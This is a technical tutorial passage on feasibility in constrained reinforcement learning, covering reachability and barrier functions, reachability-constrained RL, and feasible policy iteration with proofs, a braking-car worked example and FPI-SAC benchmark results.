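F* describes whether some policy can keep a state safe, while F^π describes whether the particular policy π does. In their tutorial *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) add that feasibility also depends on the constraint used in training, which may differ from the real limit. They call a state initially feasible if some policy can meet the training constraint from there. It is endlessly feasible if the constraint can still be met at every later step, whichever permitted policy the controller follows.

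If the training constraint for the small braking car only requires the next gap to be zero or more, the state (2, 3) passes even though a collision is already certain. The state (3, 3) also passes, but the constraint allows the car to hold its speed there, which makes a collision unavoidable. Both states are therefore initially feasible but not endlessly feasible.

The tutorial shows the same effect in a simulated car that can brake at up to 10 m/s². A controller that checked only a few steps ahead crashed from states where it could have stopped. When it checked ten steps (one second) ahead, its feasible region was almost the maximum one. One second is just enough to stop from 10 m/s, so a faster car would need to check further ahead.

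The constraint F^π(x) ≤ 0 avoids this problem because it covers the whole future in a single test. An algorithm can use the F^π of the policy being optimised, in which case every feasible state has some policy that satisfies the constraint. It can also use the F^π of an earlier policy, which requires the next state to stay within that policy's feasible region. This region may be smaller than the maximum feasible region. Feasible policy iteration takes the second approach and enlarges the region in each round.

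### Functions that learn from violation flags

The cost value function (CVF) is already familiar from the CMDP. With c(x) = 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, it is

F^π(x) = Σ γ^t c(x_t), with the recursion F^π(x) = c(x) + γF^π(x′).

Costs are never negative, so the sum is zero only if no violation ever occurs.

The constraint decay function (CDF) depends only on the first violation. If that comes after N steps, then

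F^π(x) = γ^N, with the recursion F^π(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x))γF^π(x′).

The factor 1 − c(x) stops the calculation at the first violation. The CDF is 1 in a state that already breaks the limit and 0 in a state from which π never breaks it.

The two functions have the same zero level set but can rank unsafe policies differently. With γ = 0.9, a policy that breaks the limit once, at step 2, has a CVF of 0.81, while one that breaks it permanently from step 20 has a CVF of 1.22, so the CVF ranks the first policy as better. Their CDFs are 0.81 and 0.12, which reverses the ranking. The choice of function matters in infeasible states, where every policy breaks the limit. Yang and colleagues point out that, with exact calculations, it doesn't affect the feasible region or the best policy inside it.

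Neither function can be negative, and a neural network will rarely output exactly zero on the feasible region, so the designer has to accept small positive values as feasible. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.01 on the CDF, a policy that is certain to crash after 44 steps passes. A stricter threshold would reject more of these policies, but also more states that are feasible.

### The worst future value of h

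The Hamilton-Jacobi reachability function uses the size of h instead of a flag:

F^π(x) = max_t h(x_t), with the recursion F^π(x) = max{h(x), F^π(x′)}.

The Hamilton-Jacobi reachability function is positive if the system ever breaks the limit, and otherwise measures how close the system comes to breaking it. It is named after the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, the continuous-time counterpart of its recursion.

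The table follows the small car from (2, 3) under full braking, with γ = 0.9. The car stops one unit past the wall and stays there.

| Step | State (g, v) | h = −g | CVF | CDF | Worst future h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 3) | −2 | 8.1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

All three functions are positive at (2, 3), even though the limit still holds there. They differ more in feasible states. Under full braking, a car at (3, 3) stops at the wall and a car at (10, 3) stops seven units short of it. The CVF and CDF are 0 for both states, while the reachability function is 0 for the first and −7 for the second. An error of 0.5 in the reachability function could therefore change the classification of the first state but not the second. For this reason, Yang and colleagues prefer the reachability function in their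 tutorial when h is a continuous quantity such as distance.

Control engineers traditionally compute this function from a known model on a grid of states. With 100 points per dimension, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 points and a six-dimensional one needs a trillion. Neural networks avoid the grid, but their approximations usually lack formal guarantees.

### Why the reachability function needs a discount

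The recursion for the worst future h is not a contraction. For a car parked at a gap of 5, the next state is the same as the current one, so the recursion becomes F = max{−5, F}, and every number from −5 upwards satisfies it. If a network's initial estimate is 3, the updates never correct it.

In 2019, Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed a discounted version, which *λ-Reachability* (2026) gives for a fixed policy as

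F^π(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), F^π(x′)}.

Here γ acts like the probability that the episode continues. For the parked car with γ = 0.9, the guess of 3 becomes 2.2, then 1.48, falls below zero after five updates, and converges to the correct value of −5. The new recursion is a contraction, so an algorithm can learn F from sampled transitions without a model.

But the function it learns is no longer the worst future h. For the car at (2, 3) under full braking, the discounted value is 0.61 instead of 1. The sign is still right there, but this isn't always so. Consider the late-braking policy, which holds its speed while the gap exceeds 2 and so always crashes at speed 3:

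| State | Worst future h | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Discounted, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 1 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| (5, 3) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| (8, 3) | 1 | −0.76 | 0.81 |
| (23, 3) | 1 | below zero | −0.06 |

With γ = 0.9, the function classifies (8, 3) as feasible, although the policy crashes from it in four steps. The large gaps along the way lower the value. With γ = 0.99, the same mistake occurs further from the wall. The discounted function is never larger than the true one, because (1 − γ)h + γ max{h, F} can never exceed max{h, F}. It therefore keeps every feasible state but may add infeasible ones, so it meets the last three conditions for a feasibility function but can fail the first.

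The discounted function approaches the true one as γ tends to 1, but learning slows down. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a later recursion with a tighter contraction, which can converge faster. Another option is to discount h itself, using F(x) = max{h(x), γF(x′)}. This is also a contraction, and it keeps the correct sign because multiplying by γ^t cannot turn a positive h negative. At (8, 3) it gives 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. But over an infinite future it gives every feasible state a value of zero, which loses the safety margin. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) compares several discounted formulations in search of one that suits reinforcement learning and keeps the original meaning of reachability.

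### Barrier functions

A control barrier function B starts from a region instead of a policy. The designer chooses B so that B(x) is positive wherever the limit is broken, and so that in each state some action satisfies

B(x′) − B(x) ≤ −α(B(x)),

where α is an increasing function no larger in size than its input. If B(x) ≤ 0 and the controller takes such an action, then B(x′) ≤ 0 as well. The region B(x) ≤ 0 is therefore a forward invariant set under any policy that respects the inequality. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) compares these functions to Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to show that a system settles down. Much of this literature, including *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018), reverses the sign and calls a state safe when h(x) ≥ 0.

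For the small car, B = v(v−1)/2 − g describes the maximum feasible region. Full braking leaves B unchanged while the car is moving, so braking satisfies the inequality throughout that region. Outside the region, no action lowers B, so the inequality fails. The tutorial's definition requires the inequality to hold in every state, but it only needs to hold inside the region to keep the car there.

The choice of α determines how quickly the car may use up its margin. Let α(B) = 0.1B, so the car may lose at most 10% of its margin per step. At (13, 3), B is −10. Holding speed would raise it to −7, above the permitted −9, so the car has to brake. A rule that only keeps the next state feasible would let the car hold speed until the gap was below 6. Setting α(B) = B makes the α condition the same as that rule.

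In the tutorial's continuous car example, the barrier function is kv² − d, where d is the distance to the obstacle. At 10 m/s, k = 0.5 requires 50 metres of clear road, which is far too cautious. According to the tutorial, k = 0.05, which requires 5 metres, gives the maximum feasible region. Five metres is the correct stopping distance in continuous time, but the tutorial's simulation moves the car at the old speed for 0.1 seconds before each reduction takes effect, so stopping takes 5.5 metres. A hand-made barrier function can be slightly wrong even for a car with a known model and two state variables.

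| Function | Recursion or condition | Learns from | Model needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVF | c + γF(x′) | violation flags | no | distant violations look like zero |
| CDF | c + (1−c)γF(x′) | violation flags, up to the first | no | distant violations look like zero |
| Reachability | max{h, F(x′)}, usually discounted | distance to the limit | for grid methods only | discounting enlarges the region |
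| Barrier | B(x′) ≤ B(x) − α(B(x)) | h and the dynamics | usually | region too small, or not invariant |

The table describes the usual kind of barrier function, which is designed by hand. Some researchers instead train barrier functions from data, which reduces the need for a model. Engineers also use barrier functions to filter the actions of a finished controller.

### Reachability Constrained RL

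F* on its own leads to the safest policy, which ignores reward. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, combined the reachability function with reward. Their problem depends on where the episode starts:

- from a feasible starting state, maximise V^π(x) subject to F^π(x) ≤ 0;
- from an infeasible one, minimise F^π(x), which makes the worst violation as small as possible.

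If episodes can start anywhere in the maximum feasible region, any policy that meets these constraints has that whole region as its own.

Nobody knows the feasible region in advance, so Yu and colleagues train on all starting states with a multiplier network λ(x), like the one Ma and colleagues used in FAC. The actor minimises the average of −V^π(x) + λ(x)F^π(x), and dual ascent raises λ(x) where F^π(x) is positive. At infeasible states λ(x) would grow without bound, so Yu and colleagues cap it. The penalty then dominates the reward at those states, as the formulation requires.

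λ(x) can fall after it has risen, unlike a multiplier driven by violation flags with a zero budget, because the reachability function is negative wherever the policy keeps a margin. At the edge of the maximum feasible region, for example at (3, 3), the best possible F is zero, so there is still no slack to bring λ(x) down.

Yu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges with probability 1 to a policy that is locally optimal, but not necessarily the best overall. The theorem applies to finitely many states and actions, with smooth function approximators and step sizes that make the critics learn fastest and the multiplier slowest. The equivalence with the original problem holds only as the cap on λ(x) goes to infinity. They also assume "strict feasibility", but their definition requires only a policy with F ≤ 0 at every feasible starting state. Slater's condition would require F < 0,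 which is impossible at (3, 3).

A more serious gap is that the proof uses the discounted recursion to obtain a contraction, then treats the recursion's solution as the true worst future h. For the late-braking car, the two values have opposite signs at (8, 3) with γ = 0.9, so convergence under the discounted function does not by itself prove that the final policy stays within the real limit.

The paper lists further differences between the theorem and the experiments. The experiments use continuous states, neural networks of unknown smoothness and a limited number of updates. They approximate the step sizes the theorem requires by giving the critics the highest learning rate and the multiplier the lowest.

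The first experiment used a double integrator, a point mass whose position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5. Its acceleration is at most 0.5, so a mass moving at speed 2 needs a distance of 4 to stop. The learned region closely matched the numerical solution, while a controller with a barrier constraint had a smaller region. This is good evidence that the method can find the right boundary in two dimensions, where the answer can be computed numerically.

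In the second experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to track a circle spanning heights 0 to 2 while staying between 0.5 and 1.5, so it could not follow the whole circle without breaking the limits. The soft actor-critic version of the method reached zero violations and tracked the permitted part closely. SAC-Lagrangian and a fixed penalty earned more reward but broke the limits. With the barrier version, the quadrotor stayed within the limits but flew almost horizontally.

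That last comparison depends on how the researchers set the barrier. They required h to rise no faster than 0.1 times the remaining margin. Midway between the limits the margin is 0.5, so the quadrotor could move towards either limit at a speed of only 0.05. With a less restrictive setting, it might have tracked much better. The zero-violation result also comes from only four fixed starting positions per evaluation, all chosen because the quadrotor could hover there safely. Two of these positions were 0.03 from a height limit, but the quadrotor always started at rest, so the evaluation did not cover starts with it already moving towards a limit.

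The remaining experiments used three Safety Gym tasks, where simulated sensors detect the robot's surroundings and h depends on the nearest obstacle. A PPO version had the lowest violation rate, and its reward was similar to or higher than that of the versions with hand-made safety functions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method causes more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the feasible region.

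### Random environments

Most of this theory assumes that a state and an action determine the next state. In a random environment, the CVF becomes an expected sum of future flags, which is zero only if violations have probability zero.

Unbounded noise usually makes it impossible to guarantee that a state can be kept safe forever. Suppose a robot tries to hold its position half a metre from a wall, but at each step a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres moves it away from that position. The robot hits the wall if the error in that direction reaches five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million per step. Over a million steps, the robot has a 25% chance of hitting the wall, and over an infinite run it is certain to. If every position has some such risk, the maximum feasible region is empty, even though some positions are much safer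 than others.

One response is to accept a small risk. With random transitions, the CDF becomes the expected value E[γ^N]. If this is at most ε, the probability of a violation within T steps is at most ε/γ^T, because γ^N is at least γ^T whenever such a violation occurs. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the probability of a violation within 100 steps is at most 2.7%. The tutorial reserves the CDF for deterministic systems and distinguishes it from a safety critic, which estimates the probability of a future violation in a random system.

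Averaging is riskier with the reachability function than with violation flags, because safe outcomes can cancel unsafe ones. If an action's worst future h is −1 with probability 99% and 1 with probability 1%, the average is −0.98, so the action looks comfortably feasible even though it causes a violation once in a hundred attempts.

The other response is to assume a bound on the noise and plan for the worst case. If the error never exceeds 0.4 metres, the robot half a metre from the wall is safe for ever. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the classical form as a game in which the controller works to keep the system safe and the disturbance pushes it towards failure. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) uses worst-case disturbances for tasks in which the system must also reach a target. Its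 recursions need a discount too, and their solutions approach the undiscounted ones as the discount nears 1. Feasibility again has an exact meaning, but only for disturbances within the bound, and a wider bound leaves fewer feasible states.

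## Feasible policy iteration: the algorithm, its proofs and a worked example

Feasible policy iteration (FPI), described by Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) in *Feasible Policy Iteration*, uses the feasibility function to sort states into two groups. It improves the reward only in states from which the current policy never breaks the limit, and improves safety in all others. Multiplier methods instead subtract the feasibility function from the reward as a penalty.

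### Three steps in each round

Let π_k be the policy after k rounds, V_k and F_k its value function and feasibility function, and X_k its feasible region. Each round has three steps.

1. Policy evaluation computes V_k, as in ordinary policy iteration.
2. Region identification computes F_k by repeating its recursion until the values settle. This gives X_k, the set of states where F_k(x) ≤ 0.
3. Region-wise improvement chooses a new action for every state. Inside X_k, it takes the action u with the largest r(x, u) + γV_k(x′) among those with F_k(x′) ≤ 0. Outside X_k, it takes the action with the smallest F_k(x′).

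The constraint F_k(x′) ≤ 0 means that the next state must also lie in X_k, so X_k is a forward invariant set under the new policy. The old policy's action always meets this constraint, because if the old policy is safe for ever from x, it is also safe for ever from the next state it reaches.

Outside X_k, the policy update ignores the reward and minimises the constraint decay function (CDF). The CDF is γ^N when the first violation is N steps away, so minimising it postpones that violation as long as possible. If an action leads to a state x′ in X_k, the old policy never violates the constraint from there, so F_k(x′) is zero and no other action can achieve a lower value.

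Postponing a violation does not necessarily make it less harmful. In the braking example, a car at gap 0 and speed 2 is certain to hit the wall at the next step, at speed 1 if it brakes or speed 3 if it accelerates. The CDF is 1 after either action. *FAITH* (2026) divides the states in the same way but, where a violation is unavoidable, minimises the peak harm, meaning the largest future value of h. Braking limits that value to 1 here, so under this rule the car would brake.

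### How the formulation changed

Yang and colleagues first posted their paper in April 2023 and revised it in January 2024 and March 2025. An earlier version used only the CDF. Its convergence theorem showed that if a round changes neither F nor V, the policy is optimal. A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies, so FPI must eventually reach such a round, but this argument gives no useful limit on how long that takes.

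The 2025 revision extends the theory to other feasibility functions, using monotonicity and contraction conditions, and adds a convergence rate. It also places FPI in a framework called actor-critic-scenery, in which the "scenery" is the feasibility function. The policy improvement rule stayed essentially the same.

The revision's abstract describes FPI as the first foundational dynamic programming algorithm for safe reinforcement learning. Dynamic programming methods, including policy iteration, compute values from a recursion between neighbouring states. The earlier version, however, mentioned safe dynamic programming by Chow and colleagues, who restrict the policy with a Lyapunov function. The stronger argument for FPI's novelty is Yang and colleagues' criticism that methods using such functions usually confine the policy to too small a region, whereas FPI's region grows to the maximum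 feasible region.

### Why the feasible region never shrinks

From any state x in X_k, the new policy's first action leads to a state in X_k, because the constraint rules out every other action. The same constraint applies in every later state, so the system never leaves X_k. Every state in X_k satisfies the limit, so the new policy is safe for ever from x, and x belongs to X_{k+1}.

The rule for states outside X_k makes the region grow. If a safe state outside X_k has an action that leads into X_k, the new policy takes that action or another one that also does. Each round therefore adds at least every safe state that can reach X_k in one step.

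The CDF also satisfies a stronger condition, F_{k+1}(x) ≤ F_k(x) in every state, so the first violation never comes sooner under the new policy. To see why, compare the old and new actions at x. The new action leads to a state with the same F_k or a lower one, which gives

F_k(x) ≥ c(x) + (1 − c(x))γF_k(x′),

where x′ is the next state under the new policy. The same inequality holds at x′, so the right-hand side can be expanded again and again along the new policy's path. After n expansions, the unexpanded part is at most γ^n, which tends to zero. The rest is γ^N for the new policy's own first violation, or F_{k+1}(x).

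This stronger result can fail for a function that takes negative values inside the region, such as the reachability function. Under full braking from (10, 3), the worst future h is −7. If the improved policy drives right up to the wall, the worst future h rises to 0, so the reachability function rises even though the region has not shrunk. The CDF cannot rise in this way because it is zero throughout the region. From here on, F stands for the CDF.

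### Why the value never falls inside the region

Inside X_k, the old action is one of the permitted actions, so the best permitted action is at least as good:

V_k(x) ≤ r(x, u) + γV_k(x′), where u is the new action.

Because x′ is also in X_k, the same inequality applies to V_k(x′). After n substitutions, the right-hand side is the sum of the new policy's first n discounted rewards plus γ^n V_k(x_n). If rewards are bounded, the last term tends to zero as n grows and the sum tends to V_{k+1}(x), so V_{k+1}(x) is at least V_k(x).

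This is the usual proof for policy iteration, except that the system must also stay in X_k for the inequality to apply at each step. Outside X_k, the new policy is chosen without regard to reward, so its value can fall sharply.

### How quickly the region and the values converge

With F* as the CDF of the safest possible policy, the first half of the convergence theorem is

max |F_k − F*| ≤ γ^k max |F_0 − F*|,

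where both maxima are over all states. The proof uses an operator R* that looks one step ahead and takes the safest action:

(R*F)(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x))γ min_u F(x′).

The new policy π_1 starts with the safest action according to F_0 and then does at least as well as π_0, so F_1 ≤ R*F_0. The same argument gives F_2 ≤ R*F_1. Applying R* to a smaller function never gives a larger result, so F_2 is at most R* applied twice to F_0, and F_k is at most R* applied k times to F_0. Each application multiplies the largest distance from F* by at most γ, which proves the bound.

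For the CDF, the initial distance is at most γ, because F_0 and F* are both 1 in unsafe states and F_0 is at most γ in safe states. In a feasible state F* is zero, so the bound gives F_k(x) ≤ γ^(k+1). After k improvements, the policy therefore either stays safe forever from a feasible state or breaks the limit no sooner than step k + 1. This holds even if the first policy is not safe from any state.

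The second half of the theorem concerns reward and holds only for states in X_0. Let V*_0(x) be the highest value of any policy that never leaves X_0. Then

V*_0(x) − V_k(x) ≤ γ^k max (V*_0 − V_0), with the maximum taken over X_0.

V*_0 is the best value for a policy confined to the region that the first policy kept safe. If that region is small, V*_0 may be far below the best value that a safe policy can achieve, and V_k can satisfy the bound while remaining equally low.

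The corrected proof again compares FPI with repeated one-step updates, but this time each update takes the best action that stays in X_0. FPI may choose from those actions and, as its region grows, from others too, so it does at least as well. The printed proof mistakenly uses an update that also allows actions leading out of X_0, although it has established the required inequality only inside X_0. The inequality may fail outside X_0, because a state there can lose value when the policy learns to stop there instead of crashing. The corrected proof avoids this problem, so the theorem still holds.

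### The braking car, starting from "hold speed"

The small braking car receives a reward equal to the distance it moves at each step, and γ = 0.9. The gap never grows, so if it starts at 10 or less, the car has 44 safe states (11 gaps at each of four speeds). The CDF is the same for every collision, so all collisions can count as one more state.

The first policy, π_0, always holds the current speed, so a moving car eventually hits the wall. The feasible region X_0 therefore contains only the parked states, and V_0 is zero in all of them.

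In the first improvement, a stationary car has to stay where it is. If it accelerated from (10, 0), it would reach (9, 1). Another policy could easily stop the car from there, but π_0 would hold speed 1 until the car hit the wall, so (9, 1) is outside X_0 and the constraint rules out accelerating.

A moving car is outside X_0, so the new policy minimises F_0(x′). At speed 1, braking parks the car and reduces F_0 to zero. At speed 2, braking postpones the collision longer than any other action if the gap is at least 1. At speed 3 there is one awkward case:

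| State | After braking | F_0 | After holding speed | F_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (0, 2) | 0.9 | collision | 1 |
| (3, 3) | (1, 2) | 0.9 | (0, 3) | 0.9 |
| (4, 3) | (2, 2) | 0.81 | (1, 3) | 0.9 |
| (6, 3) | (4, 2) | 0.729 | (3, 3) | 0.81 |

At (3, 3), braking leads to (1, 2), from which the car can still stop, and holding leads to (0, 3), from which it cannot. The two actions still tie because F_0 measures what happens if π_0 takes over at the next step, and π_0 would crash immediately from either state.

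If the program breaks the tie by braking, the first improvement finds the whole maximum feasible region. If it instead keeps the old action whenever there is a tie, X_1 contains every feasible state except (3, 3), where π_1 still crashes at the second step. F_1(3, 3) is 0.81, while F*(3, 3) is zero. The largest initial distance from F* was 0.9, so the theorem guarantees a distance of at most 0.81 after one improvement, and this example reaches that bound.

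The second improvement resolves the tie. Under π_1 a car at (1, 2) brakes and stops safely, so F_1(1, 2) is zero, while F_1(0, 3) is 0.9. The new policy therefore brakes at (3, 3), and that state joins the region.

In the same round, parked cars can start to move. The state (9, 1) is now in X_1, so accelerating from (10, 0) satisfies the constraint and earns a reward of 1 instead of 0. At every state in X_1, π_2 chooses the highest speed that keeps the next state in X_1. From (10, 0), the car moves at speeds 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 1, then stops exactly at the wall.

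The table shows what happens from five starting states when the algorithm breaks ties by keeping the old action. A number in the table is the value of a state in the policy's feasible region.

| Start | π_0 | π_1 | π_2 | π_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0 | 0 | 7.93 | 7.93 |
| (10, 1) | crash at step 11 | 0 | 8.43 | 8.43 |
| (6, 2) | crash at step 4 | 1 | 5.34 | 5.61 |
| (3, 3) | crash at step 2 | crash at step 2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
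| (2, 3) | crash at step 1 | crash at step 2 | crash at step 2 | crash at step 2 |

The third improvement is needed because π_2 could not use (3, 3). From (6, 2), π_2 covers the remaining distance at speeds 2, 2, 1 and 1. Once (3, 3) is in the region, π_3 can accelerate through that state and cover the same distance at speeds 3, 2 and 1. No safe policy does better than π_3 from any feasible state.

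The row for (10, 1) shows that value can fall at states outside the region. Under π_0, the car collects a discounted reward of 6.5 in the ten steps before it hits the wall. Under π_1, it stops at once and loses all of this reward. The monotonicity result allows this fall because (10, 1) was outside X_0.

### What the value bound promises the parked car

The value bound from the starting region, X_0, is useless for this car. X_0 contains only parked states, and the car can stay in X_0 only by never moving. V*_0 and V_0 are therefore zero in all of these states, so the theorem guarantees only that later values will not be negative. Every policy meets that bound, because rewards in this example are never negative. A policy that never moved from (10, 0) would meet it at every round, although the best safe value is 7.93.

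Yang and colleagues respond that any policy in the sequence can count as the first one, so the bound can restart once the region has grown. If it restarts at π_1, the target at (10, 0) is already the true optimum. The target at (6, 2) is 5.34, below the true optimum of 5.61, because a policy confined to X_1 cannot use (3, 3). If the bound restarts at π_2 or later, the target is the true optimum in every feasible state.

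Restarting solves the problem for the car, but it requires knowing that the region is large enough. A designer who has only the sequence of policies cannot tell from the value bound whether her region is the equivalent of X_0 or X_1. The bound on F helps somewhat, because a car that starts in a feasible state outside X_k must survive at least k steps before it crashes. In that time it can visit each of the 44 safe states at most once, since repeating a state would make it follow the same path for ever. No feasible state can therefore remain outside the region after 44 improvements. This is a loose bound, since the car needed only two, but it is far smaller than the number of possible policies, which is 6^22, or more than 10^17.

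A simpler method would first apply R* repeatedly to find the maximum feasible region, then run ordinary policy iteration using only actions that stay in that region. Its reward guarantee would from the start refer to the best safe policy. Yang and colleagues consider it inefficient to wait until the region is found before improving the reward. In the car example, FPI does benefit from not waiting, because its second improvement raises the value at (10, 0) from 0 to 7.93 while still adding (3, 3) to the region. But for a small problem with a known model, the simpler method has the clearer guarantee, and the car example provides no evidence that FPI would need less computation overall.

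### Why FPI does not oscillate or need a recovery step

FPI has no λ to adjust, so it cannot cycle as dual ascent does. Inside the feasible region, it excludes any action that leads out of the region, however much reward that action earns. In the two-route problem with a zero budget, FPI would switch to the slow route at the first policy improvement because that route has F = 0, whereas dual ascent could choose the fast route 16 times before switching.

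The difference is larger for the robot that can cross a line by a distance a, where every finite λ leaves some violation. If any crossing counts as a violation, F is zero only for a = 0. An exact FPI update therefore chooses a = 0, whatever the reward for crossing, and so satisfies the hard state constraint without needing a finite optimal multiplier.

In exact FPI, each policy is safe from every state where the previous one was, and its return from those states is at least as high. Because of this monotonicity, an engineer can stop after any round and deploy the latest policy without testing the earlier ones.

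FPI also doesn't need a recovery step like CPO's, which ignores reward for the whole policy, because the old action always satisfies the constraint inside X_k and there is no constraint outside it. FPI can repair unsafe states and improve the reward in the same round because it applies a different objective in each region. The first policy improvement in the car example is an exception, since the parked states have no other permitted action, so the reward there cannot rise.

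These advantages come partly from solving an easier version of the computational problem. Exact FPI can change the action in one state without affecting any other, whereas updating CPO's neural network for one state also changes the policy elsewhere. The two methods also solve different problems, because a CMDP with a positive budget lets the designer accept some violations in return for more reward, and FPI as defined here does not.

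### What the proofs assume

The theorems apply to the tabular case, where the dynamics are deterministic and known, there are finitely many states and actions, and the algorithm computes V, F and the best action in every state exactly. For infinite spaces, Yang and colleagues replace the tables with neural networks, so the theorems no longer apply directly.

A moving car can be completely safe when the dynamics are deterministic. Suppose instead that the brakes fail independently in 1% of attempts, leaving the speed unchanged. A car at speed 1 with a gap of 100 would hit the wall after 101 failures in a row, which has a probability of 10^(−202). *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) counts a state as feasible under a policy only if every state that the policy can reach with non-zero probability satisfies the limit. By that definition,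 only the parked states would be feasible. The monotonicity proofs still hold for a finite random problem if each update averages over next states, but they may then guarantee safety only for a car that never moves.

The dynamics must be known because the improvement step compares the next states for all actions, including ones the controller has never tried. In the example above, the program calculates each x′ from the rules, so it can complete every round without the car moving. *FAITH* assumes deterministic but unknown dynamics, so its controller has to learn the consequences of actions from data.

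Finiteness guarantees that the best action exists and that the process ends. In an infinite state space, F_k may approach zero in a feasible state without equalling zero. The policy then avoids a violation for more steps after each round but still violates the constraint eventually. The bound on F would hold for every k, yet the state might never be added to the region. After 100 improvements, a designer could be sure only that the first violation would not occur before step 101.

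Exact evaluation is difficult even for the car. If region identification starts from F = 0 everywhere, the first pass marks only the collision state, and each further pass marks states one step further from a collision. Under π_0 a car at (10, 1) crashes at step 11, so F stays at zero there for the first 11 passes. A program that stopped after five would wrongly classify the state as feasible. Starting from F = 1 never classifies an infeasible state as feasible, but the value for a parked car then falls to 0.9, 0.81 and so on without reaching zero, so the program would find no feasible states after any finite number of passes.

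One wrong value can undo the guarantee for many states. Suppose that after the first improvement the program wrongly records F_1(0, 2) as zero. The next policy is then allowed to enter (0, 2). From (2, 2), holding speed to reach it earns at least 2, while braking earns 1, so the policy holds speed and the car collides on the following step. A car that starts parked at (10, 0) now passes through (9, 1), (7, 2), (4, 3) and (2, 2) before that collision, although π_1 would have kept it parked. The maximisation makes such errors more dangerous because the reward favours fast states near the wall, where misclassifying a state does the most harm.

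## Feasible policy iteration with neural networks: approximations, results and the shortage of violations

A single wrong feasibility value can make the braking car hit the wall, and a neural network gets almost every value slightly wrong. Training the network on some states also changes its output in others. Yang, Zheng and colleagues nevertheless built FPI-SAC, a neural version of FPI for continuous states and actions. It still improves reward in one region and safety in the other, but it replaces the exact calculations with gradient updates based on soft actor-critic (SAC).

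### How FPI-SAC works

Exact FPI compares the next states of all actions, which requires a model of the system. FPI-SAC needs no model because it trains an action-feasibility network, G(x, u), on stored experience. G estimates the constraint decay function (CDF) when the system takes action u in state x and follows the policy afterwards. The training target is

c(x) + (1 − c(x))γG(x′, u′),

where u′ is the policy's action in the next state x′. A slowly changing copy of the network supplies G(x′, u′), so the target does not jump with every update. The last layer keeps the output between 0 and 1, the range of the CDF.

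In a state that already violates the constraint, c(x) is 1, so the target is 1 for every action. An exact G therefore could not help a robot inside a hazard choose between ways out. Any guidance has to come from the network's errors or from what it has learned about nearby states.

To update the policy, the algorithm samples an action u in each stored state and compares G(x, u) with a threshold p, set to 0.1. If G is below p, training reduces

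α log π(u|x) − Q(x, u) − (1/t) log(p − G(x, u)).

Q is the lower of two estimates of long-run reward, and the term with α encourages varied actions. If G is at or above p, training reduces G without using the reward. Exact FPI classifies states, but this test classifies individual actions, so two actions sampled in the same state can have different objectives.

The last term is a logarithmic barrier like the one in IPO. It pushes G away from the threshold p with a strength of 1/(t(p − G)), which is 20 when t = 1 and G is 0.05 below p. The algorithm raises t by 10% every 10,000 iterations, so t is about 13,800 after a million iterations. The push then reaches 20 only if G is within 0.000004 of p.

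Yang, Zheng and colleagues prefer the barrier to dual ascent because its intermediate solutions always satisfy the constraint, which keeps the feasible region from shrinking. This holds only if G is accurate and the steps are small. Late in training, the barrier leaves a safety margin of only a few millionths, and a network's errors are likely to be much larger.

FPI-SAC adds the reward and safety losses without a multiplier, but their relative size still matters. G never exceeds 1, while Q reaches the hundreds on a task with a return of 2,800 over 1,000 steps. Because feasible and infeasible states share one policy network, large reward gradients from feasible states may also change the actions in infeasible ones, a problem that a tabular policy would not have.

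### What a threshold of 0.1 permits

As with ALaM's limit of 0.1, a state passes the test at γ = 0.99 if its first violation is at least 230 steps away, even if that violation is certain.

In a deterministic system, this is often harmless. When the robot comes within 230 steps of a violation, G rises above p and training starts to reduce it. The threshold causes trouble only if the robot can no longer avoid the violation by then. A car that can stop within a few dozen steps still has enough time. Yang, Zheng and colleagues therefore justify the threshold for systems in which avoiding violations for some finite number of steps is enough to avoid them forever.

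Random risks are harder to catch. SAC's policy chooses actions at random during training, so G is an average over possible outcomes. A state passes if it carries just under a 10% chance of immediate violation and no risk later. It also passes if the risk is 0.11% at every step, because the CDF is then

0.0011/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9989) ≈ 0.099.

Over 1,000 steps, that risk produces a violation in two thirds of episodes. Waiting does not help, because G stays at 0.099 and never triggers the safety objective.

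### Four control tasks

Yang, Zheng and colleagues tested FPI-SAC on four simulated control tasks. A car had to follow another within set distances, a car had to stay in its lane, a pendulum had to swing upright within angle limits, and a quadrotor had to track a circle within height limits. They trained each algorithm three times and tested it from a grid of feasible starting states.

The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation, followed by a return score in brackets. A random policy scores −1. A score of 0 matches model predictive control, which plans ahead using a known model and here approximates the best safe controller.

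| Algorithm | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPI-SAC | 0 (−0.01) | 0 (−0.25) | 0 (−0.10) | 0 (−0.03) |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0 (−0.20) | 0 (−0.22) | 0 (−0.59) | 8.9 (−5.81) |
| CPO | 4.2 (0.17) | 100 (−17.56) | 0 (−0.04) | 0 (−0.06) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 (−1.54) | 8.7 (−0.36) | 2.9 (−0.62) | 100 (−94.34) |
| SAC with a barrier function | 4.2 (−0.07) | 0 (−3.84) | 8.7 (−1.34) | 31.1 (−28.43) |

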